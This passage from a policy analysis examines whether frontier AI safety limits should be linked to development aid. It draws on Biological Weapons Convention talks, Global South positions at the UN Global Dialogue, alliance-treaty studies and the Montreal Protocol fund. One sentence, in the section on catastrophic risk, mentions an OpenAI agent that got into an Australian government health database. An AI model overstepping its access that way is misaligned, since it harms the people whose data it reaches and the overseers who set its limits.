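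McKibben and Western mention an exception that resembles an AI bargain. Political scientist Christina Schneider found that economically weaker EU members supported enlargement in exchange for policies that brought them large financial benefits. McKibben and Western think such deals happen only in extraordinary conditions, but a treaty limiting frontier AI would probably be negotiated in those conditions.

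They expect their finding to hold for international bargaining generally, and they are probably right about reneging. The EU has institutions that make members keep agreements, while an outside state would have little recourse if a frontier state stopped paying. Other parts of the finding may apply less well outside the EU. Most of the 70 proposals could have passed despite a few objections and would still have bound the outvoted governments. A treaty cannot bind a state that refuses it, so the other states have more reason to pay for its consent. Presidents and prime ministers would also take more interest in a treaty on frontier AI than in most EU directives, and they can overrule a ministry, although a legislature may still reject one of the two treaties.

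Advocates of a narrow accord can also learn from the study, because a text on a single subject can contain trades. For example, an outside government that cared most about who revises the computing threshold could accept inspections in return for a seat on the body responsible.

### The biological weapons talks

Governments are now trying to negotiate assistance and compliance side by side under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention bans the weapons but has no formal system for checking compliance, and talks on a protocol to add one broke down in 2001. Article X obliges members to cooperate on peaceful uses of biology, but *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that each state interprets this obligation for itself.

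In 2022 BWC members created a working group to consider seven topics, including assistance and compliance. They also decided to develop two mechanisms, one to organise assistance and one to review scientific developments. Their decision, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), provides for a single report, adopted by consensus when the group completes its work, but leaves unclear whether the mechanisms could start sooner.

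The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, thought they could. In December 2024 he proposed that a special conference adopt the two mechanisms first, to encourage the discussion of verification, according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session, fourth day* (2024), one of a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that Russia stopped the talks on the second-to-last evening by asking whether the provision for one final report also covered the mechanisms. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs records the objection without naming Russia. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, rejected Russia's interpretation, and Meyer complained that the mechanisms would now "at best" be "born old", according to CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure*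 (2024).

Advocates of parallel tracks mostly worry that demands for assistance will delay security measures, but in this case assistance was delayed. That month the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) dismissed claims that the convention could not be verified and promoted its own proposals for a verification mechanism. Whatever its motives, a major power had delayed the assistance mechanism by tying it to the rest of the agenda.

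The group has since negotiated everything in one draft. In December 2025 states had agreed on about half of the text (CBW Events, 2025). By the end of the ninth session, on 21 August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent in formal or informal meetings (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). That agreement is provisional, because no state has to honour any part of the draft if the whole fails.

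The remaining few per cent include some of the hardest questions. States still disagree about export restrictions, whether verification measures could be legally binding, and the fund for the assistance mechanism. To help reach consensus, negotiators had already replaced compulsory contributions to the fund with voluntary ones. The United States then resisted a provision that would let the fund accept money from outside the membership, while the Netherlands said it would probably not contribute if the EU could not. A United Nations transcript of the closing meeting shows there was still no consensus on the fund or its steering group. One delegation would not approve a paragraph on assistance before considering the text "in its totality".

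The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Bencini warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. CBW Events reports that a few delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It has no article on assistance, so there would be no need to balance the two mechanisms.

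Negotiating the subjects together has delayed the assistance mechanism, which Meyer wanted in operation by 2025, until at least 2027. But the joint text went from half agreed to nearly complete in eight months, and separating the tracks would not have settled the dispute over the fund. The talks show that a single state can insist on treating two tracks as a package when the link between them is unclear. They cannot show whether assistance persuades states to accept a ban, because the members had already accepted this one.

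They also point to a practical burden on the countries that development instruments are meant to help. In August the chair had five small groups meeting in parallel, and some delegations had only one person available and could not follow them all. Even Australia's delegate was reading one compromise for the first time when the chair asked for approval. A small ministry would face the same problem if it had to follow a safety accord, a fund and an access agreement at once.

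### Which connection answers which objection

| Objection | Connection that answers it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A quarrel over money will delay limits on frontier AI | No link, or a political understanding | Outside states may have little reason to join |
| Frontier states will get their limits and never pay | Conditional entry into force, once the fund has received a stated sum | Payments may stop later |
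| Donors will pay once and lose interest | A shared fund that publishes arrears | Nobody can force a powerful state to pay |
| Outside states will take the benefits and refuse the limits | A shared fund that pays only members of the accord | Suspending a state also hurts the people its programmes serve |
| Ministries will not make sacrifices for each other | None of the four | Heads of government have to commit to both tracks |

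No single link answers both of the first two objections, because the condition that secures the money also lets a dispute over money hold up the limits. Which objection matters more depends on whose consent the accord needs at the start. If a few frontier states can make the limits work, they could begin without a link and use a shared fund to attract others later. If the accord would fail without outside states, a condition on the first payment may be worth the delay. In either case, the drafters should state in the text what happens to each track if the other stops, which the members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not do clearly enough in 2022.

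## The case for putting development and present harms first

The three designs so far start with limits on frontier AI, then add benefits, if any, for states without frontier developers. Many governments and campaigners in the Global South reject that starting point. They argue that AI is already changing work, public services and their countries' reliance on foreign companies, and that an agreement should address these changes before catastrophes that may never happen. Governments mostly ask for the means to develop and use AI, while civil society groups mostly ask for rules that would bind governments and companies.

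They put these cases to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

### What governments asked for

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) and China, and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group named four areas for work:

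- capacity-building, meaning help for a country to develop its own skills and institutions, as a permanent part of international cooperation
- voluntary financing to pay for it
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships and technical help as well as debate
- closer coordination among UN bodies

The group called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential, and asked for "concrete support" so that every country could put such principles into practice. It did not threaten to refuse safety rules without that support. But none of its four areas included limits on frontier systems, and it proposed to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain knowledge, infrastructure, money, technology and partnerships.

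Some help already exists, but it is scattered. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 UN bodies had 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one body (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). Software tools and research products were far more common than training.

The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries run together, asked for more than the Group of 77 did. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls for mandatory technology transfer, while the Group of 77 asked only that such transfer remain part of international cooperation. The South Centre would also treat the data that companies use to train AI as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others mine it. It wants those countries to take a real part in setting safety approaches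 and evaluation frameworks.

China and Zambia chair a separate body, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. More than 70 countries, including France and Brazil, sent representatives to one of its events in 2025, according to CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025). In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) counted four open meetings and three workshops in China, which together brought in nearly 200 representatives of member states. That averages about one representative per UN member over two years.

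The two chairs have different interests. Zambia's ambassador wants AI engagement "anchored in national priorities" (Zambia's Mission to the UN, *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event*, 2026). China is a frontier state and competes with the United States to supply AI to other countries. An agenda of training and open models would not restrict Chinese developers, but a limit on training frontier models would. At the Dialogue, China's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026). The White House adviser who spoke for the United States emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues.

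### What civil society asked for

The Global Digital Justice Forum is a coalition of 45 civil society organisations from the Global South, and the Global South Alliance is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America (CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). Three days before the Dialogue they published a list of five demands. Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) asks governments to:

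- "End AI extractivism", by which the coalitions mean taking labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South to build AI that mainly profits companies elsewhere
- apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law under which all countries share a duty and developed ones do more
- hold companies to account for abuses in data and AI supply chains
- govern data in a way that delivers global equity
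- invest in public computing power for the world

Lean (2026) reports in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the coalitions want a worldwide moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Their examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also want states to adopt a proposed UN treaty on corporate violations of human rights "without delay".

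Both coalitions object to whose experience shapes the safety agenda. In its written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks the Dialogue to move beyond the narrow focus on "AI safety" of past summits, and objects to rules shaped mainly by "hypothetical future risks". It points to the exploitation of people who label data, and to "ethics dumping", the use of experimental AI in countries that have no regulations. Neither coalition wants light regulation. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for compulsory risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems and audits afterwards. It also says that voluntary safety commitments have failed, and many advocates of a narrow accord would agree.

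Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, question the governments' case as well in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They criticise the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself, because it leaves out who profits and whether AI helps development at all. They also found that the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussion. These criticisms complicate any plan to offer access in exchange for signatures, because a ministry may value a grant of computing power highly while the people subject to its AI systems gain nothing or end up worse off.

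### What the consultation can show

Before the Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency and helped run the meeting.

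The form limits how strongly this result supports putting development first. It listed seven themes from a General Assembly resolution and asked each respondent to choose up to four, without ranking them. The published ranking therefore probably reflects how many respondents chose each theme. For example, 50 governments might care most about safety and 50 about human rights. If all 100 chose their main concern and capacity-building, and 30 in each group also chose the other group's main concern, capacity-building would come first with 100 choices and the other two would get 80 each, even though no government cared most about capacity-building.

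The theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" also meant different things to different people. The Global South Alliance chose this theme, but not capacity-building, and explained that trustworthiness must include democratic oversight and public accountability. Safety's lead among civil society groups therefore includes support from a coalition that dislikes the safety agenda.

The result does not show that rich and poor countries disagree. More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Aneja and Gupta. Many of the groups that put safety first may therefore have come from the same countries as governments that did not. The ITU's announcement does not separate the answers of rich and poor governments, and respondents were self-selected. Some civil society organisations said they had no chance to engage and described some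 consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to a later event report from the Global Network Initiative.

The form also did not require governments to make trade-offs. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and it was not asked whether it would refuse limits on frontier AI unless it received help. The consultation is therefore fair evidence that capacity-building has wide appeal among governments, which is useful to a negotiator looking for something to offer, but it is not evidence of what any of them would require in order to sign.

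UN Secretary-General António Guterres departed from the governments' order in his opening speech. He put safety first among four priorities, with common baselines for frontier systems, and capacity third (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*). The co-chairs' summary of the meeting is closer to the governments' view. It lists AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation as areas of emerging convergence, but not limits on frontier systems (UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

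### Sharing and dependence

In their 2025 Tech Policy Press essay, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij argue that "sharing" may reproduce dependence, because the giver keeps the technology and sets the terms, and that talk of "benefits" leaves out how much of the profit came from poorer countries' resources. They compare benefit sharing to foreign aid, which rival powers use to win influence, and expect that on its present course it will strengthen the United States and China. On this view, offering a state benefits in return for its signature gives it no more control over the technology.

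A generous offer can leave a country worse off. Suppose a government saves 4 a year by running its hospitals on a subsidised foreign system. After three years it has gained 12, but moving the hospitals to another supplier would now cost 15. The provider can demand any concession that costs the country less than 15, such as support in a trade dispute, because giving in is cheaper than switching. In the worst case, the country ends up almost 3 behind where it started. Doubling the subsidy does not help if the hospitals then rely on the system twice as much, because the country gains 24 but faces a switching cost of 30.

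Lower switching costs do help. If open models and local engineers brought the cost down from 15 to 5, the provider could extract no more than 5, and the country would keep at least 7 of its 12. The South Centre wants open-source AI partly for this reason, saying it avoids lock-in to a single supplier's technology. The Global South Alliance blames such lock-in on a lack of interoperability standards, which let different systems work together. The two coalitions point out that even open models often run on infrastructure that a few companies own, so they propose a public computing network with research centres in many countries.

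Governments make their own version of this argument. The Group of 77 expects the next divide to be about "the capacity to shape technology", which includes developing, governing and adapting it. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN Scientific Panel likewise traces the AI divide to unequal capacity to influence development as well as unequal access. The Global Digital Justice Forum goes further and warns of "adverse incorporation", in which efforts to close the gap bring poorer countries into an unequal system on bad terms. The Group of 77 and the Forum both want developing countries to have a say in how AI develops, which compensation does not provide.

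A good reply to part of this objection is that most dependence on foreign AI comes from the market and would exist without any treaty. Lean cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major language-model platforms in August 2025. A country that refused a safety accord to protect its independence would still use those models, and would get nothing in return for refusing. Some payments also reduce dependence, such as training engineers or building a regional computing centre. The objection therefore counts heavily against free subscriptions and subsidised services, and much less against payment in general. However, no payment gives a country a vote on what frontier companies build.

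### Which demands a side payment could meet

Advocates of a narrow accord could satisfy some of these demands without adding to its obligations, but others would need separate rules.

| Demand | Who made it | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, training and stronger institutions | Group of 77, South Centre | A side payment, for example through a fund |
| Public computing power | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | A side payment, if the users help to run the facility |
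| Freedom to make one's own AI rules at home | Group of 77, South Centre | An accord that leaves other subjects alone |
| A part in setting safety standards | South Centre | Seats and votes in the accord's own bodies |
| Control over national data | South Centre | Rules on data, outside a narrow accord |
| A moratorium on systems that threaten human rights | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | Rules on present harms |
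| Binding accountability for companies | Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance | A separate treaty or a much wider accord |

Money is the easiest thing to supply, but it is still scarce. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. The Group of 77 asked only for voluntary financing, which rich governments can readily accept because it is easy to stop paying.

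Giving developing countries a part in setting standards would require frontier states to give up some control but little money. This demand is also the easiest to fit into a narrow agreement, which would need a body to revise its thresholds anyway and could reserve places on it for developing countries. Those places would be of little use to governments that cannot send anyone. In April the Group of 77 asked the Dialogue's organisers for travel support so that developing countries could attend.

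A narrow accord meets countries' demand for freedom to make their own rules without any added concession. A moratorium on biometric recognition or spyware would reduce that freedom. Advocates of development and advocates of rights can oppose a treaty limited to safety together, but they would disagree about what should replace it.

### Where the two groups divide

Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared the governments' speeches in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. Uruguay had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so the same delegation mentioned rights only when it spoke for itself.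 That suggests the omission reflects what the whole group could agree on and is weak evidence of what each member thinks.

Other governments put human rights at the centre. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, called for AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions, including the two behind the joint statement, urged states to treat AI governance as "a fundamental human rights issue rather than solely a developmental one" (Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026)).

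The division matters for linkage because a rule that benefits a country's citizens can be a loss for its government. In the bargaining theory section's example, the developing country G gained 1 from rules on present harms, and only the frontier state F left when negotiators added them. But a ban on mass biometric surveillance would also restrict G's police. If G's government counted the rules as a loss of 3, its total would fall from +2 to −1, and it would leave too. Human rights rules could therefore drive away some of the outside states that advocates of linkage hope to win.

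Ayalew and his co-authors think access to AI, with the ability to govern its conditions, is the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. If they are right, an agenda that puts "development and present harms" first would in practice put development first and delay action on rights, as a narrow accord does. Civil society groups answer that access without safeguards can equip a government to watch its own population, and that a treaty's worth does not depend only on how many governments support it. The groups may be able to agree on child protection, which is in the co-chairs' summary. Guterres has also proposed a pledge under which companies would test any system a child can reach.

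### Whether catastrophic risk can wait

Poor countries have strong reasons of their own to fear a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would do the most damage where hospitals are weakest, and a state without computer security specialists would recover slowly from a large cyberattack. Present harms and future risks have also become harder to separate since the Global South Alliance wrote its submission in April. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health database was a frontier system, and the harm fell on an outside state.

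However, the time a small ministry should give a risk depends on how much it can do about the risk, as well as on the country's exposure. Kenya's signature would do little to restrain an American laboratory, and Kenya could free-ride on limits that others accepted. By contrast, whether Kenya has a competent AI regulator depends largely on Kenya and its donors. A government could believe every warning about loss of control and still sensibly send its one negotiator to the talks on capacity. But if every outside state reasons this way, the United States and China will write the limits to suit themselves, which is the outcome the Group of 77 most objects to.

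Capacity building and safety also support each other in places. The South Centre's list of gaps to close includes the ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". A country with this ability could check imported models itself and contribute to incident reporting under an accord. Funding it would not, however, pay for the data centres and connectivity that many governments want more.

Several outside states have asked for limits. Singapore, a member of the Group of 77, proposed the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September. Türkiye's president asked for a common legal framework the same month, although his country's statement in Geneva had left out human rights. The chair's statement from China's AI conference in July backed both stronger safeguards for frontier models and capacity-building in the Global South, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement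 backs global AI cooperation* (2026). China issued the statement as host, so it does not prove that every participant agreed.

Civil society also supports more of the narrow agenda than its criticism suggests. The five coalitions' list of uses that states should prohibit or suspend includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The last item is close to the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council, so these critics oppose limiting the list to such a ban. They can press for a longer list at the second Dialogue, which Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

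## Does linkage bring reluctant states in? Alliance treaties and the Montreal Protocol

Advocates of a single bargain expect that offering access will bring in states that would otherwise refuse limits on AI. Theory shows that this can happen, but not how often. The best evidence on how often comes from older negotiations over military alliances, farm trade and the ozone layer.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

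A list of treaties that cover more than one issue can't show how often linkage works, because it leaves out the talks that failed. Suppose 20 alliance treaties contain trade terms. The list would be the same whether governments had offered such terms in 25 negotiations and succeeded four times in five, or offered them in 80 and succeeded one time in four.

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, the political scientist Paul Poast (2012) combined a database of alliance treaties with original data, drawn from published diplomatic histories, on European alliance talks that ended without a treaty. In one such case, in 1816, Spain asked Britain to help suppress rebellions in its colonies, but refused when Britain wanted the colonies opened to trade in return. Alliances are a suitable test of linkage because governments usually negotiate defence and trade separately, so a trade clause in an alliance is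 very probably a deliberate link. The full data, which Poast (2013) describes in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not.

Governments do not offer trade terms at random, so including failed negotiations is not enough to make the comparison fair. Sceptics argue that states add issues to a treaty only when they were likely to agree anyway. Poast therefore used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not and compares how often the two groups succeeded. When he later applied the method to the years before 1860, he matched on features including the size of the smallest army, the number of states, whether they were neighbours, whether war was close and whether they had negotiated before.

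In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast found that offering to add economic terms raised the chance of agreement in alliance talks by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. If talks succeeded half the time without an offer, they would have succeeded about 86 per cent of the time with one.

That figure is probably too high. Historians may not mention trade offers made in failed talks, which would make the recorded offers look more successful than they were. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the largest effect consistent with his data fell to 23 points. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an offer, 12 for trade and eight for aid, so the trade result rests on at most 12 cases. Matching can also account only for recorded factors. If a government desperate for an ally offered trade terms and made other concessions that nobody recorded, matching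 would attribute the result to the trade terms.

For 1815 to 1859, Poast found the opposite: trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he urges great caution because the sample is so small. His explanation is that few governments valued free-trade agreements until Britain and France signed the first major one between European powers in 1860, and some suspected that free trade mainly served Britain. An AI package that offered subsidised models could fail in the same way if governments thought that accepting them would lead to dependence.

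In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Other states hesitate to keep promises to buffer states because they are so often invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, fewer attacks by third parties, and less invasion and occupation than other buffer states. This may be because an ally with trade at stake loses more by abandoning the alliance. But an ally that already cared more about the buffer state would also have been more willing to trade with it.

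Because alliances concern a state's survival, Poast expects linkage that works there to work in many other negotiations. That inference is weaker for an AI safety accord, because the accord would also protect states that refuse to join. A state that refuses an alliance goes without its protection, so trade terms only have to add to a benefit that is already excludable. In a safety accord, nearly all of the incentive to join would have to come from the linked benefit, and it would have to be enough for far more governments than the five in the largest negotiation Poast studied.

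### Linkage and domestic lobbies

Governments also have to satisfy people at home, and linkage can change who lobbies them. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied US negotiations with Japan and the EU from 1970 to 1999 over farm trade, which is among the hardest sectors to open. If negotiators discuss beef alone, farmers oppose the deal and hardly anybody supports it. Adding cars and electronics to the talks gives manufacturers who want to export a reason to press their own government to give way on beef.

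An earlier version, Davis's *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), found linkage to be the most important source of leverage for major policy reform in both Japan and Europe. The link had to be part of an institution, such as a formal trade round with a common agenda. Otherwise a government could settle the easy issues and drop the hard one, and exporters would have no reason to spend effort on farm policy. Poast objects that Davis used the institutional setting as a stand-in for linkage and did not record whether anyone had made an offer.

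If Davis is right, an AI package needs beneficiaries who will lobby for it. In an outside state these might be universities and health ministries that expect to receive computing power. In a frontier state it is less clear who would lobby, because the companies that would face the limits are often the ones that would sell the access. A paid access programme might reduce their opposition, but it would not create a rival lobby as large as the exporters were in farm trade. The package would also need a forum that can negotiate both the limits and the access, and the UN Global Dialogue cannot.

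### How China and India joined the Montreal Protocol

Davis studied rich trading partners, and Poast's states were mostly European. The clearest success in bringing developing countries into a global regime is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and everyone benefits from it whether or not their government has signed the treaty.

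The first version of the protocol offered developing countries little. Those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years. According to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), many of them saw the accompanying text on technology and subsidies as little more than a promise. China and India refused to sign and insisted that industrialised countries pay the extra costs of giving up CFCs.

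China and India used few CFCs at the time. In June 1990 the Protocol's 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of world production and consumption, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But the members worried about growth. By 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that rising use in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the rules, because developing countries had a ten-year delay. That delay was meant to attract developing countries, but it made their participation much less valuable.

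At the London meeting that month, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with a budget that reflected the value of new members.

| Date | Membership | Fund for 1991–1993 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | China and India attend the London meeting as non-parties | $160 million, and up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties" |
| June 1991 | China deposits its accession on 14 June | $200 million |
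| June 1992 | India joins | $200 million |
| December 1992 | Both are members | $240 million |

The London text does not name the countries that would trigger the larger sum, but UNEP's record leaves little doubt that they were China and India. The agency's head, Mostafa Tolba, told the meeting that two of the states still outside represented over a third of mankind and needed incentives to join. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) records that a week after China's accession, the parties added $20 million to each of the next two years' contributions. The $240 million figure comes from a British minister's answer in Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament, and suggests that the remaining $40 million followed India's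 accession.

In June 1990 both countries' delegates undertook only to recommend the amended text to their governments, although Pfluger says the countries signed then. *Indian report will stir up Copenhagen meet*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, dates India's signature to June 1992 and connects the two-year delay with ratification of the London changes. The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1992) shows that the amendment got the twentieth ratification it needed on 12 May that year. India therefore joined within weeks of it becoming certain that the promise of money would take legal effect.

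### What the fund promised, and who controlled it

The London amendment committed the fund to covering "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of obeying the Protocol after subtracting any savings. Eligible costs included converting factories, closing equipment early, buying patents, retraining workers and importing substitutes. Contributions had to come on top of existing aid. Developed countries paid according to the scale used for the UN budget, with no country paying more than a quarter of the total, so the United States owed $13.3 million a year.

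Donors and recipients shared control of the fund. Its executive committee had seven members from each group, and a decision without consensus needed a two-thirds majority that included most members of both. The amendment also made developing countries' obligations depend partly on the support they received, recognising that their ability to comply would depend on money and technology arriving. If a country could not comply because this support had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat, and other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the case.

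Donors were slow to pay at first. By the end of June 1992 the fund had received $39.1 million of the $53.3 million due for 1991, according to UNEP's *Report by the Chairman of the Executive Committee* (1992). The committee had by then approved projects worth $27.2 million to eliminate about 25,000 tonnes of the chemicals, and the largest share, almost $10 million, was for China. The committee also refused to pay for factories wholly owned by countries outside the Protocol, so the benefit could still be withheld from non-members.

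The payments stayed large after the recipients joined. According to the Multilateral Fund's own table, its budget was $510 million for 1994–1996, at least $450 million for every three-year period after that, and $965 million for 2024–2026. Including the original $160 million, the budgets total about $6.2 billion. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved nearly $345 million for India alone, according to UNEP. Every UN member eventually joined the Protocol.

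### Money, trade restrictions, substitutes and visible harm

The fund was one reason to join, and the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties were another. From January 1990 members had to ban CFC imports from non-parties, and from January 1993 they had to stop exporting CFCs to them. In 1991 they adopted a list of products containing CFCs that they would also refuse to import from non-parties.

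The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade restrictions were central to stopping countries from free-riding. Suppose, for example, that joining costs a country 4 a year, and each member that refuses to trade with it costs it 0.1. With 20 members, staying out costs 2, so the country stays out. With 60 members, staying out costs 6, so it joins, which raises the cost of staying out for the rest. Past 40 members, every remaining country wants to join, and once all have joined nobody has to apply the restrictions. Barrett also considers the threat believable, because if members kept trading freely, CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty.

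Pfluger instead calls side payments the dominant factor for both China and India, with trade sanctions second. The two views are closer than they look, since Pfluger relies on Barrett for the point that side payments can greatly improve an agreement when the parties' interests differ sharply.

Membership records support both explanations. More than 20 developing countries, including Mexico, Kenya and Zambia, were already parties when the London meeting agreed the fund, although some may have expected money to follow. Singapore had joined even though its consumption was too high to receive help, and it was among the contributors. Money was therefore not essential for everybody. China and India, however, stayed out when the import ban began in 1990 and moved to join only after the fund was agreed. India's timing fits either explanation, since it joined just after the money became certain and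 half a year before the export ban.

Domestic politics seem to have mattered much as Davis would expect. China's environment agency was weak, and running the fund's projects gave it staff training and authority over industries, so it pressed for ratification. Chinese refrigerator exporters also wanted to keep selling to member countries. Ratification had few such supporters in India. Two-thirds of the country's CFC users were small or informal businesses that the government could hardly identify, and its environment ministry expected the phase-out to be costly and unpopular.

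Cheap substitutes helped by keeping the cost of compliance low. By November 1992, scientists advising the parties reported that eliminating the chemicals had become much cheaper than they had estimated in 1989, and that the phase-out was about three years ahead of schedule, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). The harm was also measurable. A British survey had found the Antarctic ozone hole before the Montreal talks, and satellites tracked the losses afterwards.

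Measurable harm was not enough for China, however. Pfluger quotes an official of its environment agency who accepted that a damaged ozone layer would hurt the Chinese most, but said the call for modernisation was so irresistible that the country would keep producing the chemicals. Waslekar's team and other advocates of a narrow AI accord rely heavily on shared fear, but China accepted the danger and still wanted to be paid. Because all four conditions were present in a single treaty, nobody can say how much any one of them would have achieved alone.

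### Paying compliance costs under an AI accord

The Protocol offers AI negotiators a tested formula, which is to repay the extra cost of compliance minus any savings, but most outside states would receive very little under it. Suppose an Indian refrigerator maker had to spend $3 million on new equipment and $500,000 more on coolant, and saved $1 million in running costs. The fund would pay $2.5 million. Kenya has no frontier AI training to convert or close. If it joined an AI accord and hired 20 officials at $50,000 each to handle reports and inspections, its extra cost would be $1 million a year. A fund that repaid this would cover Kenya's compliance costs but give it no further incentive to join.

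A country like Kenya mainly gives up the option of training powerful models later, which is not counted as a conversion cost. Advocates of a narrow accord can reply that an option a country is unlikely ever to use is worth little, so repaying administrative costs and adding a modest benefit might be enough. A government with serious AI ambitions will value the option more highly.

The formula suits middle powers with large data centres better, because they would have measurable expenses for security, audits and delayed training runs. But paying states for capacity they give up would reward those that build it first. The parties at the London meeting foresaw this problem and allowed the fund to set cut-off dates for compensating plants that closed early. An AI fund would also need a cut-off date.

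The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weakest on technology transfer. India feared depending on foreign companies for chemicals it could not make, which critics called green imperialism. In response, the protocol required members to ensure that the best safe substitutes were transferred on fair terms. Each factory that received a substitute made fewer dangerous chemicals, so sharing the technology also improved safety. With AI, the closest substitute for training a frontier model is using someone else's, which would still leave a state dependent on others. Sharing training methods would reduce that dependence but could spread the capabilities the accord is meant to control.

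The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions have a closer equivalent in AI. Customs officers can count advanced chips as they counted drums of CFCs, but online services are harder to stop at a border.

By 1990 the main producers had joined the Montreal Protocol and were paying to bring in countries that might become large producers later, whereas the United States and China have accepted no common limits on frontier AI. The Protocol is therefore good evidence that money can widen a regime that the leading producers already support, but it is not an example of outside states and their demands bringing the leaders in.

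The Protocol gives some support to both sides of the argument over sequence. Its members began with controls and a grace period, as advocates of a narrow accord recommend, and added the fund three years later. But the two largest holdouts did not join until the fund existed. Donors did not regard the fund as a general model, and one major contributor told the London meeting that the programme should not be a precedent for other negotiations. Pfluger also thinks the combination of feasible payments and credible sanctions is unlikely to recur.

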